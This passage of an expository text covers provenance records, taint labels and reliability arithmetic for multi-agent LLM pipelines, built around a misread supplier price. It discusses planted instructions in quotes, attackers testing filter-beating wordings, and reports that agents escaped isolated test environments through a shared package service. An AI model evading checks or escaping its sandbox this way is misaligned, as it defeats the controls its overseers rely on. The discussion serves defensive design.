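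A pipeline can pass a record of lineage from one step to the next instead of recovering it after the text has changed. Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested whether passing the record along also keeps the text from changing. They used only claims labelled "not enough info" in FEVER, a fact-checking dataset based on Wikipedia. The available evidence neither supports nor contradicts these claims.

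Each claim passed through five agents in a row. Each agent was a separate model call with no memory of earlier ones, asked to write a concise "verified" summary for the next agent. No agent received new evidence, so none could verify anything. In the text-only version, an agent saw only the previous agent's text. In the other version, it received the claim with its support status, source, evidence and transmission history, and had to return all of these in a fixed JSON format.

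The experiment used five small open models: Qwen3 8B, Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B Instruct and Granite 3.3 8B. In one arrangement, a single model did all five stages. Cao and Dou repeated this with each model and combined the results. In the mixed arrangement, the models always ran in the order Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Granite. Every claim went through each pipeline three times with different random seeds.

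Cao and Dou measured changes in meaning with a model that estimates whether one text follows from another. They compared every output with the original claim in both directions. If each follows from the other, the two are equivalent. If the original follows from the output but not the reverse, the agent has added something. For example, "the supplier delivers within two weeks" might become "the supplier delivers within two weeks and pays for shipping". If only the output follows from the original, the agent has dropped part of the claim. The remaining outputs either contradict the original or lose it altogether.

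The program first checked for contradiction, with a threshold of 0.65, and then required a probability of at least 0.30 that one text followed from the other. These thresholds gave the best agreement with the labels on 145 examples, which a language model had assigned and a person had corrected. The 0.30 threshold is fairly lenient, so some outputs counted as equivalent may contain small changes.

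A separate measure split each output into factual statements and calculated the share that neither the original claim nor the supplied evidence supported:

unsupported share = unsupported statements / max(all statements, 1)

The table shows the results after the fifth agent. All rows except the last are percentages of outputs.

| Outcome at stage five | Same model, text only | Same model, with record | Mixed models, text only | Mixed models, with record |
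|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 62.67 | 96.95 | 31.33 | 95.73 |
| Added something | 14.67 | 0.49 | 28.93 | 0.67 |
| Dropped something | 3.87 | 0.04 | 6.73 | 0.13 |
| Contradicted the claim | 11.37 | 1.57 | 20.67 | 2.07 |
| Lost the claim | 7.43 | 0.95 | 12.33 | 1.40 |
| Unsupported share | 0.311 | 0.021 | 0.590 | 0.029 |

In the same-model pipelines, only 74.73% of the text-only outputs were still equivalent after one agent, and the next four agents reduced this by another 12 points. Even a short pipeline can therefore change a claim considerably. In the mixed pipeline, the share fell most sharply at the fourth stage, from 79.27% to 41.60%, when the pipeline switched to Mistral. The order of the models never changed, so the experiment can't show whether the drop was due to the model, its position or the text it received.

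The record made a large difference, but it is unclear which part of it was responsible. Cao and Dou changed the format and added all the information at once, and they leave tests of the individual parts to future work. An agent asked to return a claim in a named field may copy it regardless of its support status. The mixed pipeline gives some reason to suspect this, because in its first three stages with the record, every output was equivalent and the measured distance in meaning from the original was 0.000. Testing a pipeline that passed only the claim, in the same format, would help separate the effect of copying from that of the lineage.

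Copying would still be useful when a claim should pass through unchanged. But the purchasing pipeline has to turn a price into a total and a total into a recommendation, and the experiment didn't test whether a record survives changes like these.

Preserving a claim's meaning also doesn't make it true. Every claim lacked adequate evidence at the start and still lacked it at the end, so the record helped the models pass on unsupported claims more accurately. This is an improvement if the next reader sees the status and takes it into account. Cao and Dou measured whether agents retained the status, but not whether anyone made better decisions because of it.

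### Keeping the record outside the model

The models preserved the claim more reliably than the record. An output passed the record check only if it was in the right format, contained a claim, and repeated the status, source, evidence and history correctly. In the same-model pipelines, between 84.32% and 93.57% of outputs passed at each stage. In the mixed pipeline, almost all outputs from the first three models passed, but only 64.60% of Mistral's did, even though 95.80% of Mistral's outputs kept the original meaning. Someone reading only the claims would have had little reason to suspect that about a third of Mistral's outputs had failed the record check.

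Granite scored 99.93% at the next stage without necessarily repairing the damage, because the check compared each output only with the record supplied to that agent. An agent could pass by copying a record that was already wrong. Cao and Dou warn that the scores don't measure whether any record survived the whole chain.

The surrounding program should therefore keep the record, and the model should return only new content. The program can record which inputs it gave to a call, which model answered and when, and attach these facts to the answer without asking the model to repeat them. The list of inputs is complete even if the model omits a source, though it may include inputs that didn't affect the answer. The basic FIDES loop is conservative in the same way, but it tracks a single label instead of individual sources.

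### A record for the misread price

Wang and colleagues suggest that such a record should distinguish relations a program can log from those someone has to judge. The program can log that it gave a scan to the extraction model and that the model produced a price, but establishing that the scan supports the price requires comparing the two. The record should therefore also state whether each link was logged by the program, inferred afterwards by a person or model, or declared by the agent itself. Declared links are the least reliable, because a model can cite a passage it didn't use or one that doesn't support its claim.

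Adapted to the purchase, a minimal record for the misread price could look like this:

| Field | Entry | Filled in by |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Quote 88, unit price, version 1 | Program |
| Value | €42 | Extraction model |
| Kind | Extracted, as opposed to observed directly, inferred or revised | Program |
| Produced by | Extraction step, model and version, session, time | Program |
| Inputs | The scan and the extraction instructions | Program |
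| Derived from | The area of the scan where the model located the price | Model, as a declared link |
| Operation | Reading text from an image | Program |
| Trust label | Untrusted, from the supplier | Program |
| Support | Not checked | Whoever checks it, with the method and date |
| Status | Current | Program, when a newer version or a correction arrives |

The total gets its own record, with the price and quantity as inputs and multiplication as the operation. The recommendation's record lists the total and the budget as inputs, and the order's record lists the recommendation. A buyer who doubts the order can follow these links back to one area of the scan and compare the printed digit with the stored one. If the price turns out to be wrong, the buyer can follow the links forwards to find what to retract.

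The support field needs particular care because the €42 derives from the printed price of €92, which doesn't support it. If the program filled in "supported" whenever it found a source, it would approve the very misreading that the record is meant to help uncover. The company also has to decide beforehand how strong the evidence must be, so that a person or model can check support consistently. Wang and colleagues treat this threshold as part of the annotation rules, since nobody can determine it from the graph.

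More detailed logs wouldn't show whether the order depended on the price. Wang and colleagues recommend logging individual steps and putting the remaining effort into making them replayable and setting clear rules for judging support. For the purchase, this means saving the exact instructions, tool results and model settings. An engineer could then change the price to €92, rerun the later steps with the ordering tool disabled and see whether the agent still requests the order.

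If the agent saves "P-117 costs about €40" as a note, the program should store a record with it that lists its kind as "inferred", since the model rounded the figure, and its input as version 1 of the price. When another session retrieves the note, the program should log the query, the notes it returned, whether each was still valid, and which step received them. Without this log, the company could see where the note came from but not which later purchases had used it.

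Suppose a new quote then gives a price of €95. The program should store it as a new version of the same item and mark the old version as superseded. It should keep the old version because someone may need to explain an earlier order. If the program saved the new price under an unrelated name, a later search could return both prices and the agent might choose the wrong one. The old note also needs a new status because it derives from the superseded price. None of the memory systems that Wang and colleagues reviewed fully supported handling conflicts or checking a memory against its evidence.

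How far the record can be trusted depends on who can edit it. No provenance system in the survey was reported to protect its logs against later changes. An ordinary log is usually enough for finding a fault, because the same people write and read it. In a dispute with a supplier, an auditor would want evidence, such as a digital signature, that the company hadn't altered its own record. A signature wouldn't show that the entries were correct when written, so a properly signed record could still contain the €42 price.

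## Why a yes-or-no mark fits model error badly

Most of the marks described so far have two values, such as tainted or clean for a field and poison or sound for a number. This works when somebody knows which value applies, for example because they know whether a supplier could have written a document. But when the program has to set the mark, nobody knows whether a model has misread a digit. The program has at best an estimate, and forcing an estimate into two values causes several problems. Security engineers can defend their marks against each of these problems, with varying success.

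### A trusted value can be wrong

A trust label records who could have influenced a value, so a price that a model misreads from the company's own price sheet stays trusted. Counting the model as an untrusted source would mark that price, but also every other price the model extracts. If it reads 1,000 prices and gets 20 wrong, all 1,000 have the same mark, which doesn't help a buyer find the 20.

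*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, calls this kind of over-tainting "label explosion". One of its suggestions is to use soft labels, which would be graded but would still measure influence, as do GIF's scores in bits and the confidence scores that Cai and colleagues attach to their taint labels. A correctly read €92 and a misread €42 both depend heavily on the quote, so both could score high. *APPA* (2026), another system that labels data in agents, adds an "unknown" value for results from tools that nobody has labelled, and deliberately doesn't rank it between trusted and suspicious. This describes missing information more accurately, but that information is still about the data's origin.

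A defender of binary marks can reply that a label doesn't have to identify wrong prices as long as a wrong price can't do much damage. *APPA* treats the model as untrusted because it may hallucinate, reason badly or be subject to prompt injection, and its policy checks don't rely on the model behaving well. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* likewise calls for limits on actions that hold whether the cause is an attacker, a model error or a misaligned objective, and leaves reducing hallucination to others. In the purchase, the ordering tool could write a maximum price of €50 per unit on every order for this part. A supplier who charges €92 would then have to turn the order down, whatever caused the mistake.

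This works well when somebody can describe the harmful action in advance. It doesn't help if the model misreads a cheap offer as an expensive one and the company buys elsewhere, because no step breaks a rule.

### Small risks add up

An engineer could instead estimate how reliable each output is and mark only those with less than a 90% chance of being right. Suppose a pipeline has twenty steps, each right 98% of the time. No step gets a mark. But if the errors are independent and nothing corrects them, the chance that all twenty steps are right is

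0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

About one run in three contains an error, even though every step is well above the threshold. The chance that a run is still error-free drops below 90% at the sixth step.

If each step is right with probability *p*, then *N* steps are all right with probability *p*ᴺ. This chance falls to *s* after *H* = ln *s* / ln *p* steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) analyses this relation and points out that, once accuracy is high, a small improvement makes much longer tasks possible. With a model that is 98% accurate per step, half of all runs contain an error after about 34 steps. With one that is 99% accurate, it takes about 69 steps, but a yes-or-no mark with a 90% threshold treats the two models as equally good.

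The 67% is a baseline, and the figure for a real pipeline can be higher or lower. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) explains that a run may recover from an error and still succeed, and that dependence between errors can push the chance of an error-free run well above or below *p*ᴺ. For example, if a few bad scans cause nearly all the mistakes, those mistakes fall in the same runs, and most other runs have no errors.

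Experiments with agents have often found results worse than the baseline. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models in 23,392 attempts at tasks of different lengths. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the short tasks, so it should have completed about 33% (0.758⁴) of tasks four times as long, but it completed only 22.2%. The paper attributes this gap to agents' tendency to persist in an error once they have made it. Longer tasks may also be harder at each step, which would produce the same gap. The average completion rate across all ten models did not keep falling with length, going from 50.5% for long tasks to 52.1% for very long ones.

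*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that, in long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. Agents rarely recovered after a mistake. Observations like these can't separate the effect of an early error from the difficulty of the task. An experiment by Sinha and colleagues, described in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, comes closer to separating them. They gave models the knowledge and the plan they needed, then inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier steps, and accuracy on later steps fell. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, concludes that the independence of errors is a useful starting assumption but not an established law, and that long runs tend either to go well or to go badly wrong.

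A defender of the yes-or-no mark can fairly blame the threshold rather than the use of two values. If the pipeline marks every unchecked model output and lets the mark spread, a mark from the first step is still there at the twentieth. But this brings back the over-tainting that the threshold was supposed to prevent. A compromise is to set a hard limit on unchecked model calls, for example by forbidding an order after more than five. If each call is right 98% of the time, five calls in a row are all correct 90.4% of the time, and six only 88.6%. The rule is easy to enforce, but somebody has to measure the accuracy per call first, and the limit is wrong if the errors aren't independent.

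Correcting errors along the way can improve results far more than counting them. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reached the result in its title by splitting the task into the smallest possible steps and correcting errors as they occurred. Many office tasks probably can't be split into steps that are so easy to check.

### Later steps can repair an error or make it worse

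Suppose the extraction model returns €42, and the next agent notices that the company's contract with the same supplier lists €92 and corrects the price. The total is now right, but it is still marked because it derives from a marked value. If the agent had instead written that the supplier was "by far the cheapest on the market", the error would have grown, but the mark would be the same. Only 60.7% of the wrong figures that Singh and Pawar planted survived to the end of a pipeline with no checks. Errors can therefore disappear on their own, although sometimes only because an agent leaves the figure out.

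Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, tracked such changes claim by claim. They ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 chains of three, using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct. The chains produced 1,250 responses on ten topics, including photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each later agent received the original question and all the earlier answers. A program split every response into single factual claims and gave each a hallucination score between 0 and 1, based partly on its similarity to verified reference facts and partly on a language model's judgement.

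Cao and Dou report that hallucination scores can decrease while factual accuracy also declines slightly. In the chains of three agents, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last, while accuracy, measured separately as agreement with the reference facts, fell from 0.789 to 0.769. In the chains of two, the score fell from 0.413 to 0.345 and accuracy from 0.795 to 0.790.

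The fate of individual claims helps to explain how both can happen:

| What happened to the claim | First to second agent | Second to third agent | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 31.8% | 38.6% | 35.2% |
| Weakened | 18.5% | 20.4% | 19.4% |
| Error preserved | 24.7% | 17.9% | 21.3% |
| Error amplified | 8.9% | 5.6% | 7.3% |
| Deleted | 10.6% | 12.1% | 11.4% |
| Sound claim spoiled or needlessly removed | 3.4% | 4.1% | 3.8% |
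| Changed in meaning | 2.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

Later agents corrected more than half of the claims or made them less wrong, but they also deleted claims and made some sound claims worse. A response with fewer risky claims gets a better hallucination score even if it has lost some true ones.

The size of the improvement is less certain than its direction, because some of the fall from 0.422 to 0.272 could reflect a change of model. In the main experiment, GPT-5.3 seems always to have come first and LLaMA third, since each model's average score is identical to the average for its position. Jamshidi and colleagues also tried all six possible orders, and the final score ranged from 0.263 with LLaMA last to 0.338 with GPT-5.3 last. GPT-5.3 averaged 0.418 when it came first and no more than 0.338 when it came last, so seeing earlier answers does appear to have helped.

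It is also unclear how much of this would apply to the purchase. A model can correct a false statement about photosynthesis from what it learned in training. But no model has learned what this supplier charges for this part, so a later agent couldn't correct the €42 price without the scan or a contract.

To a security engineer, a mark that stays on after a correction is working as intended. *SPA* (2026), a system that labels data in long-running agents, keeps the label on rewritten text so that an attacker can't get planted text past the policy by having a model rewrite it, which may look like a correction. The results of Jamshidi and colleagues support this caution even where there is no attacker. A pipeline that removed marks whenever the hallucination score fell would have removed them while accuracy was going down. A correction from €42 to €92 can justify a new label only if a person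 or program compared the price with the contract, and the record should show that comparison.

### Some errors make no difference

With a budget of €50,000 for 1,000 units, the company should buy at any price up to €50 per unit. If the model reads €42 and the price on paper is €43, the total is wrong by €1,000, but buying is still the right decision. If the model has misread only one of the two digits, the decision is wrong only when the first digit is really a 5 or higher, because an error in the second digit still leaves the true price between €40 and €49.

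A binary mark blocks the order, or sends it to a person for approval, whether or not the doubtful digit could change the result of the budget check. That check needs the probability that the true price is above €50, which may be much smaller than the probability that the model made some mistake.

The mark can't easily reflect this, because the program attaches it before anyone knows how later steps will use the price. The accounts department uses the same field. If the true price is €49, the order is within budget but the accounts are wrong by €7,000. Costa and colleagues' system handles part of this problem by giving each tool its own policy, so the company could require an unmarked price for the accounts and set a less strict rule for the order.

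Accidental misreadings can fall on either digit of a price, and many are harmless. A supplier who hides text in a quote has no reason to turn €43 into €42, but may well want to turn €92 into something under €50. We therefore can't use how often accidental errors change the decision to estimate how often manipulated ones will, and for manipulated ones a yes-or-no mark is a reasonable choice.

### Defences against attackers don't catch honest mistakes

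Some security measures, such as the one-bit limit on yes-or-no answers in the system by Costa and colleagues, clear or relax a mark because they restrict what an attacker can send. But a model can misread a faint 9 without any attacker, and a wrong "yes" to the budget question fits the permitted form as well as a right one. A "yes" is also harder to check against the printed quote than €42 is, so limiting the answer removes a clue to the error.

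Tests for manipulation have the same gap. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) proposes a property called judgment integrity, which requires that an agent's decisions not be swayed by input changes irrelevant to the task. A model that reads every faint 9 as a 4, whatever else is on the page, could satisfy this requirement and still be wrong each time. A digital signature on the quote wouldn't help either, because authentication establishes origin and not correctness, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns.

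Still, restricting an answer to "yes" or "no" helps somewhat with honest mistakes, because it limits what they can lead to. A wrong answer has one of two outcomes, and the designer can prepare for both, for instance by choosing a supplier that accepts cancellations within a day. A mistake in free text could put the wrong part number, address or delivery date into the order. But the restriction doesn't make errors rarer, so it can't justify recording the answer as checked.

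### What a hard rule can promise against an attacker

The best argument for binary marks begins with the attacker's ability to choose the input. Suppose a filter catches 99% of planted instructions in a test set, and a similar check catches 99% of misread faint scans. The company can expect to miss about one misreading in a hundred, as long as future scans resemble the tested ones. But an attacker has no reason to write instructions that resemble the test set. Someone who tries 100 different wordings, each with an independent 1% chance of getting through, succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Someone with a copy of the filter can run those trials in private and send the company only the wording that gets through, so the filter's detection rate on that message is zero.

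*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that attackers repeatedly beat the defences for image-recognition models and have kept beating those for language models without much extra effort. It conjectures that a persistent attacker will always get past a model that tries to separate instructions from data. Adding a second model to guard the first helps less than multiplying their failure rates suggests, because an attacker can prepare one part of the input for each model. Better wording doesn't weaken a rule such as "no order may depend on an untrusted price", because the label depends on where the text entered the program.

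Hard rules are also easier to inspect. Microsoft describes their guarantees as ones "you can audit", because the labels and the policy engine don't depend on the model's judgement. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists three advantages, which all apply to the purchase. If the program refuses an order, it can report which rule and label caused the refusal. An engineer can check the rule against a specification instead of only trying known attacks. Tightening the rule is also safer than retraining a filter. If the company lowers its limit from €50,000 to €40,000, every order that the old limit blocked is still blocked, whereas a retrained filter may let through a message that the old one caught.

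These guarantees hold only if the program checks every route to the action and the software doing the checking works correctly. A capable agent may look for a way around the checks. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of their isolated test environments through a shared service for downloading software packages, which could send requests to the internet on their behalf. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the escape as a failure to apply the rules everywhere rather than as evidence that such rules can't work, but it acknowledges that a complete boundary is hard to build.

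Somebody also has to write the right rule. An audit can establish that no order above €50,000 went out without approval, but not that the prices on the approved forms were correct. For that, the company needs an estimate of how often its model misreads prices.

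## Calculating with degrees of reliability

Suppose the company has tested its models on earlier quotes. The extraction model read the price correctly in 95% of them and the quantity in 98%, and the budget model got 97% of its comparisons right. The recommendation depends on all three steps and on the multiplication, which is ordinary code that we can assume never fails. We want the probability that all three steps are right. The recommendation is right at least that often, since some misreadings don't change it.

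### Three steps that all have to be right

If the errors are independent, the probabilities multiply:

0.95 × 0.98 × 0.97 ≈ 0.903

If nobody knows how the errors depend on each other, the result can still only fall within a certain range. The error rates are 5%, 2% and 3%, so at most 10% of quotes contain an error, and that happens only if no two errors fall on the same quote. At the other extreme, the quantity and the comparison go wrong only on quotes where the price is wrong too, and 95% of quotes have no error. For *n* steps with reliabilities *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, the general rule is

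max(0, *r*₁ + … + *r*ₙ − (*n* − 1)) ≤ probability that all are right ≤ min(*r*₁, …, *r*ₙ)

which gives 0.90 to 0.95 for the purchase.

It is tempting to use the minimum alone, because Biba's low-water mark works that way and because people say that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. But the minimum is the upper end of the range. It is correct only in the luckiest case, and it gets worse as the chain gets longer:

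| Chain | Worst case | Independent errors | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The purchase | 0.90 | 0.903 | 0.95 |
| 20 steps, each 98% reliable | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| 50 steps, each 98% reliable | 0 | 0.36 | 0.98 |

Taking the minimum works for trust labels, because reading another untrusted document doesn't make an untrusted context less trusted, but it doesn't work for errors, which accumulate.

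The worst-case estimate is safe but stops being useful in long chains. An engineer can avoid both guessing about independence and reporting a wide range by measuring each step only on runs where the earlier steps were right. If the model reads the price correctly in 95% of quotes, and the quantity correctly in 99% of those, both fields are right in 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94%, of all quotes. This method needs test data that covers the steps together, whereas the other rules need only one figure per step.

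### Counting one source twice

Now suppose the ordering tool also writes the price on the order form as the most the company will pay per unit. The order is right only if the total and this limit are both right. If we ignore possible errors in the quantity and the comparison, each has a reliability of 0.95. Both come from a single reading of the price, so they are either both right or both wrong, and the reliability of the order is also 0.95. Multiplying the two reliabilities would wrongly give 0.9025. If the pipeline copied the price into ten fields, multiplying all ten reliabilities would give 0.60.

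Double counting can also make a result look too reliable. Suppose an order needs a correct price and an approved supplier, and the company can establish approval from either its contract or its supplier register. A model reads each of those records correctly 98% of the time. The pipeline now has two complete justifications for the order, price plus contract and price plus register, each with a reliability of 0.931. If it treats them as independent, it calculates that at least one holds with probability

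1 − (1 − 0.931)² ≈ 0.995

The combined reliability of the two justifications cannot exceed 0.95, because both fail when the price is wrong, which happens 5% of the time. If the three readings are independent, it is 0.95 × (1 − 0.02²), or just under 0.95.

Marking each value with only a number can't prevent these mistakes. The right way to combine two values marked 0.95 depends on whether they came from one reading or two, which the number doesn't show.

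### Keeping the formula and evaluating it last

Databases have the same problem when a query combines rows that may be wrong. *Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) solves it by giving each row a symbol instead of a number. The query multiplies the symbols of rows it uses together and adds the expressions for different ways of reaching the same result. Each result then has a polynomial that records how the query produced it.

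In the paper's main example, a query on three rows *p*, *r* and *s* returns one result with the polynomial 2*r*² + *rs* and another with 2*s*² + *rs*. The query can reach the first result in three ways. Two use row *r* twice, and the third uses *r* and *s*. A plain list of contributing rows would be {*r*, *s*} for both results. It would not show that the first result can be derived from *r* alone and the second from *s* alone, which matters to anyone who trusts one row and not the other.

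Values replace the symbols only at the end, and they can come from any commutative semiring, which is a set with an addition and a multiplication that follow the familiar rules of arithmetic, but without subtraction or division. Green and colleagues prove that running a query on the symbols and then substituting values gives the same result as running it on the values directly. They also show that these rules are exactly what a database needs to reorder the steps of a query without changing the tags.

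The formula for the two justifications is *pa* + *pb*, where *p* is the price, *a* the contract and *b* the register. Different semirings turn it into different answers:

| What each symbol stands for | Both needed | Either is enough | Answer for *pa* + *pb* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean or marked (only *a* is marked) | and | or | Clean |
| The name of the source | union | union | {*p*, *a*, *b*} |
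| A score (0.95, 0.98, 0.98) | minimum | maximum | 0.95 |
| The number of copies of a row (one each) | × | + | 2 |
| The event that the source is right | both happen | at least one happens | *p*, and *a* or *b* |

The binary mark is therefore one case of the same algebra. A result that needs two values is clean only if both are clean, which is equivalent to the "or" rule of taint analysis, where a result is tainted if either value is. Ordinary taint tracking has no operation for "either is enough". It marks a result if any input was marked, much as the row for names collects every source. The method by Siddiqui and colleagues in effect adds that operation by dropping a document's label if the other documents support the same answer.

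The table omits probabilities because they do not form a semiring that gives correct answers here. If *p* stands for 0.95, then *p*² is 0.9025, which counts the same event twice. With *r* = 0.95 and *s* = 0.9, the polynomial 2*r*² + *rs* comes to 2.66, which is too large to be a probability. The program has to apply the last row of the table before it calculates a probability. That row simplifies *p*² to *p*, because "the price is right and the price is right" is the same event as "the price is right".

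Probabilistic databases store the chance that each row is correct. They attach an event to every row and combine the events while the query runs. In Green and colleagues' example, row *r* is present with probability 0.5. The result with the polynomial 2*r*² + *rs* simplifies to the event *r*, so its probability is also 0.5, not the 0.25 that squaring the probability of *r* would give.

The formula also helps after somebody finds an error. If the company learns that the model misread the contract, it sets *a* to zero. The formula *pa* + *pb* becomes *pb*, so the order still has a justification. If the model misread the price, the company sets *p* to zero, which makes the whole formula zero and leaves the order without a justification. Green and colleagues developed this kind of formula for ORCHESTRA, a system in which organisations share data, decide whose data to trust and have to pass on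 deletions.

When the sources are model outputs, "either is enough" holds for approval, because one correctly read record establishes it, but not for two readings of a price that give €42 and €92. One of them may well be right, but the program has no way to determine which. The formula is also only as precise as the list of inputs, so over-tainting can make the calculated reliability too low. If a model reads ten documents, each 98% reliable, and the program multiplies all ten symbols, the answer gets a reliability of 0.82 even if the model used only one of them.

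### The cost of an exact answer

The most direct way to evaluate a formula is to list every combination of right and wrong sources and add up the probabilities of those in which the formula holds. Three sources have 8 combinations, twenty have about a million, and fifty have about 10¹⁵. No known method avoids exponential growth for every formula.

The program can simplify many formulas so that each source appears only once, for example by rewriting *pa* + *pb* as *p*(*a* + *b*). If the sources are independent, it can then combine plain numbers from the inside out. Here it multiplies 0.9996 for *a* or *b* by 0.95 for *p*. For database queries, Dalvi and Suciu found an algorithm that returns an efficient plan of this sort, called a safe plan, whenever one exists. Green and colleagues point out that the algorithm doesn't cover their example query.

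When there is no shortcut, the program can estimate the answer by sampling. It randomly sets each source to right or wrong according to that source's reliability, then checks whether the formula holds. After 10,000 repetitions, the standard error is at most half a percentage point. The reliabilities themselves are usually less certain than that, so an exact answer is seldom worth much extra effort.

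Storing the formulas also adds overhead, about 30% for ORCHESTRA according to Gatterbauer's lecture slides in *Principles of scalable data management*. In an agent pipeline the relative overhead is probably small, because a model call takes far longer than recording what went into it. For ordinary databases, a PostgreSQL extension documented on PGXN already has a function that returns the polynomial for each row of a query result.

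### When two readings agree

Companies often try to raise reliability by reading a document twice. If two models each misread 5% of prices and their errors are independent, both will misread the same price in 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of cases.

Now suppose that 4% of the scans are so blurred that both models misread the price. Each model still has a total error rate of 5%, so it misreads only about 1% of quotes for other reasons. If those remaining errors are independent, the share of quotes on which both models are wrong is

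0.04 + 0.96 × (0.01 / 0.96)² ≈ 0.0401

This is sixteen times the figure for independent errors, although neither model has become worse. Testing each model separately would not reveal the difference.

The pipeline can check only whether the readings agree, not whether they are correct. In the worst case, two wrong readings always give the same wrong number, as might happen if both models misread a faint 9 as a 4. A price on which the models agree is then wrong 0.28% of the time if their errors are independent, but 4.1% of the time with the blurred scans, which is barely better than the 5% error rate of a single model. If wrong readings often differ, disagreement exposes some of the blurred scans and the error rate falls below 4.1%. But if the blur produces the same wrong digit every time, more readings don't help.

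The algebra can represent this if somebody gives the scan its own symbol. Let *s* mean that the scan is legible, with probability 0.96, and let *u* and *v* mean that each model reads a legible price correctly. The two readings are then *su* and *sv*, and at least one is right when *s*(*u* + *v*) holds, which has a probability of at most 0.96.

A provenance record that lists the scan as an input to both readings shows their common source. Other common causes of error don't appear in any record. For example, two models that learned from similar text may both output a familiar price in place of an unusual one. Karamolegkou and colleagues found traditional recognition systems more faithful to the displayed text, so pairing one with a vision-language model may help. However, their study compared how much the systems erred, not whether they erred on the same characters.

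Errors that tend to occur together therefore have opposite effects in different parts of a pipeline. Where every step has to be right, they raise reliability from 0.903 towards 0.95, so assuming independence is cautious. The same assumption overstates the protection from a double reading. If the company doesn't know how the errors overlap, both readings could be wrong on anything from 0 to 5% of quotes, and it can't claim that the second reading helps.

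### Uncertain〈T〉: conditions that ask for evidence

A reliability of 0.95 for the price isn't enough to determine whether the other 5% matters to the budget check. That also requires the other possible prices and the likelihood of each. *Uncertain〈T〉* (Bornholt, Mytkowicz and McKinley, 2014) introduces a data type that carries this information through ordinary code.

"Uncertain<T>: A First-Order Type for Uncertain Data" uses location data from phones as its main example. Each GPS reading comes with an error radius, but among 100 popular Windows Phone applications, only one of those that used GPS acted on it. Small errors in position can cause large errors in speed. If two locations recorded one second apart are each accurate to within 4 metres with 95% confidence, the speed calculated from them is accurate only to within 12.7 mph at the same confidence. One walk recorded with a phone included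 a speed of 59 mph. Programs can then make wrong decisions when they compare the calculated speed with a threshold. With the same 4-metre accuracy, a program that issues a ticket whenever the measured speed exceeds 60 mph has a 32% chance of ticketing a driver who is travelling at 57 mph.

A variable of type Uncertain〈T〉 represents a distribution of values of a numeric type T. When the program adds or divides such variables, it builds a graph of which quantities depend on which others instead of calculating a number. If a program calculates *A* = *Y* + *X* and then *B* = *A* + *X*, both uses of *X* point to the same node, so *X* has the same value in both places each time the program draws a sample. This prevents the double counting that happens when the program combines bare numbers.

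The program calculates only when it reaches a condition. It draws a value for each original quantity, passes the values through the graph and notes whether the condition holds. It repeats this in batches of, for example, ten until a statistical test can determine whether the condition is likely enough, or until it reaches a maximum number of samples. A plain "if speed > 4" tests whether the condition is more likely to be true than false. A programmer who wants stronger evidence can write "(speed < 4).Pr(0.9)", which requires a probability above 90%. On a 15-minute walk, ordinary conditions would have reported a running pace of more than 7 mph for 30 seconds, while the "more likely than not" version would have reported it for 4 seconds.

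In the purchase, the price could be €42 with probability 0.95, €43 with probability 0.03 and €92 with probability 0.02:

```
total := price * 1000
if (total <= 50000).Pr(0.97) then place_order
else ask_buyer
```

The total is within budget at both €42 and €43, so it is 98% certain to be within budget and the order goes ahead, even though the price is only 95% certain. If the remaining 5% were all on €92, the total would be only 95% certain to be within budget, and a buyer would decide. A single reliability score of 0.95 would be the same in both cases. How certain the total should be before an order goes ahead depends on what a mistake would cost.

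If a program orders when "(total <= 50000).Pr(0.97)" holds and refuses when "(total > 50000).Pr(0.97)" holds, it does neither when the probability that the total is at most 50000 is 95%. As with NaN, a comparison and its opposite can both fail, so the code needs a final "else" that does something safe.

In this design, experts supply the distribution of each original quantity. For GPS, they can derive it from the phone's error radius. Nobody has a comparable formula for the prices a language model might have returned instead of €42. Running the model many times produces a distribution, but it describes how much the model's answers vary, not how far they are from the printed price. A model that reads the faint 9 as a 4 every time would produce a distribution with all its weight on €42.

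Bornholt and colleagues applied the type to machine learning, using a small neural network that helps to find edges in images. The network's average error was only 3.4%, but 36% of the edges the program reported using it were false. They replaced the network's single output with the outputs of many networks that also fitted the training data. When the program reported an edge only if the evidence for it exceeded 80%, 99% of reported edges were real, but it found only 71% of all edges. They had 5,000 training examples with known answers, and they caution that the method needs a probabilistic interpretation of the network and addresses only errors on inputs that weren't in its training data. Using many versions of a large language model in the same way would be very expensive, and much of such a model's output is text, for which the type defines no arithmetic.

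The type also treats the original quantities as independent unless an expert specifies how they vary together. Two readings of one blurred scan would therefore count as separate evidence by default.

### Rely: proving a lower bound

Uncertain〈T〉 estimates reliability while a program runs, whereas Rely, a programming language from MIT, proves a minimum reliability beforehand. *Verifying Quantitative Reliability for Programs That Execute on Unreliable Hardware* (Carbin, Misailovic and Rinard, 2013) presents Rely as a language for processors that save energy by leaving out some error correction and so occasionally return a wrong result without warning.

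A programmer states the required reliability as part of a function's type. For example, `int<0.99*R(x, y)>` means that the function must return a whole number whose probability of being correct is at least 99% of the probability that *x* and *y* were both correct at the start. R(x, y) is a joint probability, so this bound holds whether or not errors in *x* and *y* are independent. R takes a set of inputs, so an input used ten times is listed only once.

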